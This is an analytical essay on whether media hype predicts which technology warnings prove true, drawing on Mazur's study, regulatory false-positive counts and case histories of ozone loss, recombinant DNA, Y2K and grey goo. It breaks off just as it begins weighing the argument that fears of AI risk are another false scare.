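The surge of coverage in September 2026 would be some evidence for the warnings about AI if heavily covered warnings had usually proved true in the past, and some evidence against them if they had usually proved false. Mazur had long argued that coverage drives public concern. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he examined 31 health warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 to see whether anything about an early warning, including how the press treated it, shows if the danger is real.

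### Thirty-one warnings, thirty years on

Mazur took his cases from *Technology and Social Shock*, a 1977 book in which Edward Lawless and his team described more than 40 episodes of public alarm. Lawless meant them as a representative sample of the technical worries then in the news. He was not testing the press, so he had no reason to favour cases that made coverage look reliable or unreliable.

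Mazur dropped the cases that involved no serious threat to human health, such as a disease of maize and an argument over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 varied widely and included thalidomide, asbestos, the Salk polio vaccine, the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), the disposal of nerve gas and injuries on artificial turf.

He then asked whether each warning had proved true, separately from whether people had been wise to heed it at the time. He read the scientific and government literature and interviewed experts, but did not assess the science himself. He generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, even if some scientists dissented, because he thought that with enough searching one can find an expert to defend almost any of the warnings.

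When the evidence was inconclusive, Mazur relied on regulators' decisions. For example, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but American rules require public exposure to radiation to be as low as reasonably achievable, so he counted the early warnings against unnecessary X-rays as true. This is the weakest part of his method, because regulators often adopt such a rule when they don't know whether a danger is real.

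By these standards, 18 of the warnings were true and 13 were false, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute that published the book. Mazur had three main findings.

**The source of a warning was the best guide.** Mazur checked where the first journalist to report each warning had heard it. Warnings from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Scientists raised the alarm about shoe-shop fluoroscopes, X-ray machines that showed how well a shoe fitted, because they already knew that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The early warnings about fluoride in drinking water came from political activists in Wisconsin who called it "rat poison".

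Part of this result may be circular. Mazur used established science to decide both which sources were reputable and which warnings were true, so a warning from outside the mainstream was at a disadvantage in both judgements. But the judgements were about thirty years apart, which gave scientists time to reject their colleagues' early claims.

Isolated warnings proved true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other health threats. But readers would have been wrong to discount global warming because it became news in 1988 alongside several other environmental alarms.

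**Hype did not predict whether a warning was true.** Mazur counted a warning as hyped if sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get it more coverage. He had expected hyped warnings to be false more often, but found that they "were no more or less likely to be valid" than warnings the press treated routinely. A story can also spread widely without anyone pushing it, but Resources reports that the volume of coverage had no apparent relation to truth either.

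Both useful signs would have misled people about *Silent Spring*. Rachel Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote about pesticides as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her book also came out soon after two other scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

### What the hype result does to the odds

The value of a sign such as hype depends on its likelihood ratio:

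likelihood ratio = share of true warnings with the sign / share of false warnings with the sign

To find the odds that a warning with the sign is true, multiply the odds before anyone looked for the sign by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In Mazur's set, the prior odds are 18 to 13, which is a 58 per cent chance of truth. He found that hype was about equally common among true and false warnings, so its ratio is about 1 and the chance stays at 58 per cent. The other two rows of the table are illustrations and not Mazur's figures:

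| Likelihood ratio for hype | Odds that a hyped warning is true | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** (hype suggests a false alarm) | 9 to 13 | 41% |
| **1** (hype tells us nothing) | 18 to 13 | 58% |
| **2** (hype suggests a true warning) | 36 to 13 | 73% |

With a ratio of 1, widespread coverage of a warning is no reason to believe it or dismiss it.

The source of a warning did help predict whether it was true, since Mazur found that scientists' warnings were true more than twice as often as others. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit this finding and his totals, that 16 of the 31 warnings came from reputable scientists and 13 of those were true, while 5 of the other 15 were. The likelihood ratio for a scientific source would then be (13/18) / (3/13), or about 3, and knowing that a warning came from such a source would raise its chance of being true from 58 to 81 per cent.

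Thirty-one cases are too few to show that hype is completely uninformative. If journalists or sources had hyped 9 of the 18 true warnings and 6 of the 13 false ones, the rate of hype would be 1.08 times as high for true warnings as for false ones, which is almost no difference. But the usual 95 per cent margin of error around that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the real chance that a hyped warning is true could be anywhere from 42 to 76 per cent. Mazur's result counts against hype being a very strong sign in either direction, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

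### When governments acted on a false alarm

A false alarm can do more damage if a government acts on it. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have proof, say it leads to much needless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this has happened. An earlier volume, from 2001, covered only real dangers that governments were slow to act on. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

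Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions:

1. The authorities had suspected a risk and imposed a measure against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count.
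2. Later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. They borrowed this term from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scale sets its lower limit at 67 per cent.

To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at individual papers. They sorted the cases as follows:

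| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence still uncertain or disputed** | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Alarm that led to no regulation** | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| **Critics had considered only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Reducing one risk could increase another** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **Regulatory false positive** | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

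The four false positives have little in common. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not do so in humans. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other irradiated foods, which later reviews found safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

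The swine flu case did the most harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain that experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading flu specialists, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population. The epidemic never arrived, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

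This false alarm began with a credible warning from the government's own scientists, not with the press. Officials took care to stop reporters from presenting the Fort Dix outbreak as a story of doom. Officially, expert agreement was also high, but the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to store the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and many of the scientists Ford consulted felt that he had already decided. Even so, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

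### Is four too few?

The same four cases had appeared in an earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied that year in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007). He welcomed the idea of checking the record but argued that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, he said, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such rules could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

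A related problem is that Hansen and Tickner's categories have no place for a warning that is right about a danger existing but greatly exaggerates it. They count acid rain as a real risk, which is fair under their definition. But a large American research programme reported in 1996 that although acid rain had damaged some highly sensitive forests, mainly of spruce and fir at high altitude, most forests were not known to have suffered.

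In practice, the bar for calling something harmless is also higher than 67 per cent suggests. Most reviews of mobile phones had concluded that they were probably not a health hazard in the first ten years of use, yet the case stayed in the uncertain group because nobody could say whether longer use was safe. At the time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If regulators had acted in all 32 uncertain cases and all the risks eventually proved imaginary, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the 88 cases. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the false-positive count depends on unresolved cases.

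The European Environment Agency has a stake in the answer, because it argues in its reports for acting earlier on signs of danger. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and suggest that some industries deliberately spread the idea that regulators overreact. To their credit, they list all 88 cases with a verdict on each, acknowledge that others might classify some differently, and refer readers to Cox's criticism.

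They go too far when they say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that governments ignored. They did not search for false negatives in the same way, so they have no figure to compare with the four false positives. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, a talk published by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, treats regulatory decisions like medical tests. A medical test's false positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly calls ill. The equivalent for regulators would be the share of harmless activities that they restricted. Calculating it would require a list of the harmless activities they left alone, which a list of complaints about regulation doesn't provide.

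### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 do not conflict

Mazur judged 42 per cent of his warnings false, while Hansen and Tickner accepted fewer than 5 per cent of their cases as false positives. The two figures answer different questions:

| | Mazur | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting list** | Health warnings that made the news | Cases that somebody had already called false alarms |
| **What they counted** | Warnings that proved wrong | Regulation against a risk that did not exist |
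| **Uncertain cases** | Judged true or false anyway | Kept in a separate group |
| **Result** | 13 of 31 | 4 of 88 |

In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies then found no link, and 10 of the original 12 authors withdrew their support for the finding. The scare was a false alarm by Mazur's kind of test, but Hansen and Tickner left it out of their false positives because no government restricted the vaccine and health agencies kept recommending it. Their figure of "4 of 88" therefore doesn't count every false alarm.

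Seven of the 88 cases came from Mazur's book, and Hansen and Tickner classed none of them as a regulatory false positive. Some, such as the alarms over chemical Mace and laundry detergents, did not qualify because they had not led to regulation. But Hansen and Tickner judged mercury in fish and MSG to be real risks, and called the 1959 cranberry scare uncertain, although Mazur had judged it false.

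Southern corn leaf blight was among Lawless's original cases. Mazur dropped it because it did not threaten human health, but Hansen and Tickner counted it as one of their four false positives.

### How the choice of list decides the answer

A third list shows a far worse record than either of these. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, asked experts and searched the literature for past alarms similar to the one over global warming. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished paper, reports that they received 71 suggestions and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to involve a forecast of catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment, calls for strong action, and support from experts, politicians and the media. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts had been accurate and that governments had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where they acted.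 They predicted that the alarm over warming would also result in harm.

Two of the alarms on the list were radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and cancer from power lines. The statistician Andrew Gelman had done research on radon and knew something about the power line scare. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he called the general approach appealing but found serious mistakes in both cases. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, meaning the effect ran in the opposite direction from the warning. This implies that radon in homes saves lives, whereas most experts believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They had also scored power lines −1, although the usual view is that the lines have no effect on cancer, which should have earned a 0. Hansen and Tickner class radon as a real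 risk and electromagnetic fields as uncertain.

The list also includes the global cooling scare of the 1970s, which its compilers described in The Washington Times (2013) as an alarm with strong support from leading scientists. Some respected scientists did expect cooling, but most of the papers that Peterson and colleagues counted pointed to warming. If the list required broad agreement among experts, it would probably not include this case.

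This list would give prior odds of 0 to 26. Zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so a person who took the list literally could never believe a new environmental warning, however good the evidence. Correcting the radon score alone would change the odds to 1 to 25. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 would then raise the chance that a warning is true from about 4 per cent to 11. The same sign would raise Mazur's figure from 58 per cent to 81. In this example, the choice of list affects the result much more than the strength of the new evidence does.

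People who look for mistaken warnings will mostly find warnings that they consider mistaken. Of the 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner examined, 28 appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), a report by the American Council on Science and Health, which has campaigned since 1978 against scares it considers baseless. The 88 cases also include global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, because books from the mid-1990s had described both as overblown.

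The opposite bias exists too. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* tells the stories of people who foresaw disasters and were ignored, including one who predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. Because the book leaves out the ignored experts who were wrong, a reader could conclude that ignored experts are usually right. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog by a professional investor, objects that thousands of equally competent people warn of problems at particular companies, and that the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones to be useful.

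Mazur's list is better than any of these because it includes both true and false warnings and because Lawless compiled it for another purpose. But a reviewer of Mazur's book in *Choice*, an American journal for librarians, pointed out that there was no comparable study of warnings that nobody hyped or heeded and that later proved true. Callendar's 1938 claim that humans were warming the planet is one example.

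Every warning in Mazur's set had made the news, so Mazur could compare hyped stories with routine ones but not covered warnings with ignored ones. If the press had ignored 60 true warnings and 43 false ones in the same years, it would have covered 18 of 78 true warnings and 13 of 56 false ones, or 23 per cent of each, and coverage would not have helped to tell them apart. If it had ignored 60 true warnings and 900 false ones, it would have covered 23 per cent of the true warnings but only 1.4 per cent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio would then be about 16, and getting into the news would be a strong sign that a warning was true. Mazur's 31 cases are compatible with both situations, so they can't show whether coverage itself predicted which warnings were true.

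Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, summarises a study of which biomedical papers newspapers covered. The study found 1,561 newspaper articles about 156 individual studies and 5 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Newspapers were more likely to cover the first paper on a subject than later ones. They never covered a first paper that found no link between a disease and a suspected cause, and they almost never reported later work that refuted a finding they had publicised. The study wasn't limited to health scares, but the pattern suggests that newspapers favour novelty and positive results. Readers therefore tend to hear of a danger before other scientists have checked it, and may never hear that later research refuted it.

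Nobody seems to have repeated Mazur's test on newer alarms in the two decades since, so it remains the best direct evidence on whether media coverage predicts which alarms prove true. But his cases are a poor match for warnings about the end of humanity. Gelman objected to comparing global warming with power lines and radon because the harm from power lines and radon was clearly limited. The same is true of contaminated cranberries and injuries on artificial turf. Gelman was still open to learning about large risks from small ones, provided that researchers made the extrapolation an explicit part of their model.

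The selection problem cannot be fixed for human extinction. Any list of past extinction predictions can include only false or undecided ones, because nobody would be left to record a true one. We would see a long run of failed predictions whether the danger had always been negligible or we had been lucky.

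## Four technology alarms: ozone loss, recombinant DNA, Y2K and grey goo

These four alarms differ in how far experts agreed, how much attention they drew and how people responded. The response can change the outcome and so make a sound warning look foolish, but lists of true and false alarms usually leave it out and give each case a short verdict. Nobody appears to have counted the coverage of all four with the same method, so the entries on attention are rougher than the figures for climate.

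| | Ozone loss | Recombinant DNA | Y2K | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who warned** | Two chemists | Biologists in the field | Programmers and consultants | An engineer, then a software executive |
| **Expert opinion at the time** | Broad support for the chemistry, dispute over the size | Wide support for a pause, doubt about the danger | Agreement on the fault, dispute over the consequences | Mostly sceptical |
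| **Coverage** | Two waves, in the 1970s and late 1980s | Strongest after the scientists' 1975 meeting | Very heavy by 1999 | A burst in 2003 and 2004 |
| **Response** | Worldwide phase-out | Pause, then laboratory rules | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Very little |
| **Outcome** | Real damage, slow recovery | No sign of the feared epidemics | Few serious failures | Nobody has built the machines |

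### Ozone loss

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, partly because they react with so little. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleague Mario Molina argued in *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. The gases would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

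Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second step, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. That September, the chemists called for a complete ban on CFC releases, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

CFC manufacturers replied that nobody had shown any damage to the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, a leading producer, called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 profile of Rowland, *Ozone Warning*, reports that an aerosol executive suggested the KGB had orchestrated the criticism. Rowland answered that the industry had no data showing CFCs were safe either.

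Independent scientists took the theory much more seriously, but their estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A reader of these reports could reasonably have thought that the problem was shrinking.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar stratosphere. The experts were right about the chemistry but greatly underestimated the loss over Antarctica.

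Ozone loss made the news in the mid-1970s because of spray cans, but it did not become a major story again until the wave of environmental coverage between 1987 and 1990. Much of the Antarctic loss developed in between, after attention had faded.

Governments also acted in two stages. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of world consumption in 1974, but other uses kept growing. On 16 September 1987, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. At the time, scientists were still flying research aircraft over Antarctica to find out whether chlorine had caused the hole. Chlorine did turn out to be the cause, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

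At a treaty meeting in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

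The recovery dates have slipped before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* compares projections of when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would return to their pre-1980 levels. In 2006 scientists expected this by 2049, and in 2022 they expected it by 2066, so the projected wait grew from 43 years to 44. Some of the 17-year shift in the date came from better models and some from unexpected emissions.

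Some emissions come from chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The treaty exempts these chemicals on the assumption that very little would leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaks are larger than assumed. If they continue at current levels, the ozone layer would fully recover around 2073, about seven years late, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

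A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working or the problem is nearly over. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica trapped cold air, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency.

### Recombinant DNA

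In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms in a test tube and copy it in bacteria. The first warnings came from biologists who did this kind of work. *Another Asilomar?*, in The Scientist, describes one fear, that the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* might become able to transmit cancer. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so an escaped one might spread. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to give the bacterium DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, but held back after colleagues objected.

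A 1973 meeting of specialists led Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll to write a public letter of concern, and Berg then chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on recombinant DNA. In 1974, according to the reference article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, a federal advisory body to draft safety rules and an international meeting. Researchers widely observed the halt, though it was voluntary.

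The scientists agreed to stop the experiments without necessarily agreeing on the size of the danger, which nobody had measured. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended the meeting, later said that scientists could hardly learn what the hazards were without doing some of the experiments.

The meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, according to *The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Takes Place*. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more protection it needed, from ordinary laboratory precautions up to sealed rooms. Researchers could also use bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The meeting led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health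 (NIH) in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

Public alarm grew after the scientists had made a plan. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on banning all recombinant DNA research. A ban would have stopped such work at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate their universities, according to the National Library of Medicine.

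Cambridge asked seven residents whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. They included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and none had done biological research. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under an adapted version of the NIH guidelines, and the city council made that recommendation law in 1977.

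Meanwhile, specialists were becoming less worried. In experiments published in 1979, American government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The DNA proved far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. As such evidence and ordinary laboratory experience accumulated, the NIH relaxed its rules, most quickly in the early 1980s. The precautions probably delayed research by no more than two or three years.

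The fear that routine gene-splicing would start epidemics was a false alarm. The evidence for this is good because laboratories around the world continued the same kinds of experiment for decades after the strict rules were greatly relaxed, and the feared epidemics didn't occur. That record is much weaker evidence about the risk of experiments that deliberately make a dangerous virus more dangerous.

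### Y2K

To save memory, programmers often stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would get 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). The same kind of error produced a late fee of about $91,000 on a New York man's video rental.

The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned in the 1970s about two-digit years, and the consultant Peter de Jager publicised the problem from 1993. Engineers could agree that the fault was real because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. Audits of 100,000 British personal computers in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the change of year, but on many of these a user could correct the date by hand.

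Experts agreed much less about the consequences of Y2K than about the fault itself. The economist Ed Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent, while others expected little more than a nuisance. By 1999 news coverage was very heavy. It often mixed the established fault with speculation about collapse, much as 1970s stories had mixed measured cooling with predictions of an ice age.

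Programmers rewrote dates with four-digit years or had the software treat low numbers as years after 2000. Owners sometimes had to replace other equipment when the fault was in its hardware. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparation at about $300 billion. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer written soon after the date change, gives a range of $200 billion to $500 billion.

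Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some radiation equipment failed at a nuclear site in Ishikawa, Japan, but backup systems protected the public, according to Silicon UK. A more harmful error went unnoticed until May. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

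Sceptics doubt that the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster, and their best evidence comes from countries that spent little. Italy and Paraguay seemed to fare as well as the United States, which spent $100 billion. Russia also had few problems, although its defence ministry had been skipping line-by-line checks of programs for lack of time, according to a Pentagon message reported by Nextgov (1999). Even people who had worked on the repairs were puzzled. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, said, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

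The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replied that poorer countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. This explanation is persuasive for Paraguay but much less so for Italy, and it can't explain Japan, which also started late but had a highly computerised economy.

A better reply is that countries benefited from each other's repairs. Much of the world ran software and equipment from the same few suppliers, so an Italian company could install a corrected program that American customers had demanded. Late starters could also use tools and lists of faulty products that others had paid to produce. Italy's experience may therefore show that a country could safely spend little when others had spent a lot, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had made the repairs.

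The critics also make a comparison that is less affected by differences between countries. Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem* notes their argument that schools and small businesses also had few problems, though many had prepared poorly. But these places mostly used ordinary computers and packaged software, while the harder repairs were in the large, old, custom-written systems of banks, insurers and governments.

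A more moderate criticism than calling Y2K a hoax is that the world overspent on it. The research company IDC estimated the excess at about $70 billion, which its analyst John Gantz called a "hype tax", according to Computerworld. That is a little under a quarter of the $300 billion total. In CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, one practitioner said that perhaps 70 per cent of the concern had proved unfounded, but that critical systems still had to be checked; until then, nobody knew which concerns were unfounded.

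On balance, the warning about the date fault was true, and the repairs probably prevented many costly failures. The forecasts of general collapse look badly exaggerated, because if they had been right, at least some poorly prepared places should have had serious trouble, even if repairs made elsewhere helped them.

### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become

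*N* = 2^(*t*/1000)

machines after *t* seconds. Ten hours is 36 doublings, which gives about 69 billion machines. If each weighed a hundredth of a millionth of a millionth of a gram, they would outweigh the Earth in about 39 hours. Drexler did not expect growth to continue unchecked, since the machines would run out of raw materials. His fear was that ones able to feed on living things might consume the biosphere first and leave only "grey goo".

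The arithmetic is right, but it does not show whether anyone could build a machine that can make copies of itself from leaves and soil and get enough energy to keep going.

The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*. He argued that people should give up research into technologies that could copy themselves and run out of control. Joy was a respected software engineer, but he had no special expertise in chemistry.

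Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's machines could not work. He argued in 2001 that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay attached. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated molecules precisely. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Their underlying disagreement was about whether machines could direct many kinds of reaction in dry conditions by positioning molecules precisely, and neither could point to a working example.

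Most other experts were sceptical. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a specialist workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. According to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the idea broke no known physical law. That is a much weaker claim than that anyone could build such robots.

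Press attention to grey goo peaked while most specialists were focused on other things. In 2003 Prince Charles's interest in nanotechnology led to banner headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo, according to *The future of nanotechnology* in Physics World. He later wrote that he had never used the phrase and did not believe the scenario. By the summer of 2004, according to Physics World, another scare story or promised breakthrough seemed to appear almost every week.

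The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their full study that July. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which companies could already make and people might inhale, than about grey goo, the most dramatic danger in the field and the one that had made headlines. They recommended prohibiting the release of free nanoparticles until scientists knew more and testing them as new chemicals, according to The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004).

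Drexler had revised his own warning a few weeks earlier in a paper with Chris Phoenix, which argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines because systems that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, still called runaway replicators theoretically possible. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of them had diverted attention from more serious issues, including competition between countries. He had therefore withdrawn the claim that the technology was likely to cause an accident, but not the claim that someone could build such a machine deliberately.

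The grey goo alarm led to little beyond voluntary guidelines. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, advised developers not to make replicators that could survive in the wild. Nobody has built anything like the machines in his book, so both the guidelines and the danger remain untested. Grey goo was a false alarm in the sense that no accident was approaching, but it is still unsettled whether such a machine is possible.

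### When people act on a warning

A quiet outcome is strong evidence against a warning only if people did little to prevent the danger. The likelihood ratio used earlier for hype also works here. A false warning will always end quietly. A true one may do so either by luck or because people acted in time. Suppose *h* is the chance that a real danger would have caused a visible disaster by now if nobody had acted, and *e* is the fraction of that chance that the response removed. Then:

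likelihood ratio of a quiet outcome = 1 − *h*(1 − *e*)

If the warning had a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand and *h* is 90 per cent, a quiet outcome changes that chance as follows:

| Response | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warning was true |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 9% |
| **Removes half the danger** | 0.55 | 35% |
| **Removes 90% of the danger** | 0.91 | 48% |

We can learn almost nothing from the lack of a disaster in the last row. A list of failed prophecies based only on outcomes will therefore count successful precautions as false alarms and make past warnings look less reliable than they were.

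The same reasoning can also make a bad warning look justified. Anyone who assumes the response was almost completely effective can credit it whenever the predicted harm doesn't occur, and people who sold or ordered the response have a motive to assume this. So *e* needs separate evidence. In the swine flu case, roughly four fifths of Americans never received the vaccine, and there was no epidemic among them either, so vaccination is a poor explanation for why the epidemic didn't happen.

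The evidence on ozone is unusually good because scientists can measure both the chemicals and the damage. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or about 10 to 20 per cent of its average size, if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 level. In 2009 he and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been lost by 2065. The simulation can't be checked directly, but it uses chemistry that scientists have since observed in the stratosphere.

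Y2K is harder to judge because every country faced the same deadline and shared many of the same repairs, so there is no unrepaired country to compare with the rest. The most useful evidence comes from tests before the deadline, when engineers set clocks forward on systems that had not yet been fixed. Complete results from those tests, including which failures would have stopped essential services and how long each would have taken to fix, would do more to settle whether the alarm was justified than comparing Italy's spending with America's.

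Waiting for that kind of evidence is riskier in some cases than in others. The biologists could pause, run tests and relax their rules within a few years. The Y2K engineers had a fixed deadline. The main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so if governments had waited for complete proof, much of the extra damage would have continued long after production stopped.

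## Arguments that AI risk is, or is not, another scare

People on both sides of the AI risk debate cite earlier scares. Sceptics argue that past panics were mistaken and that AI companies profit from fear. People who take the danger seriously answer that experts share the fear, as climate scientists did about warming. Some of them also worry that AI will divide the public by party, as warming did in the United States.

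### The argument from past panics

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most fears that a new technology would bring disaster have proved false.
2. The fear of AI catastrophe is another fear of this kind.
3. So it is probably false too.

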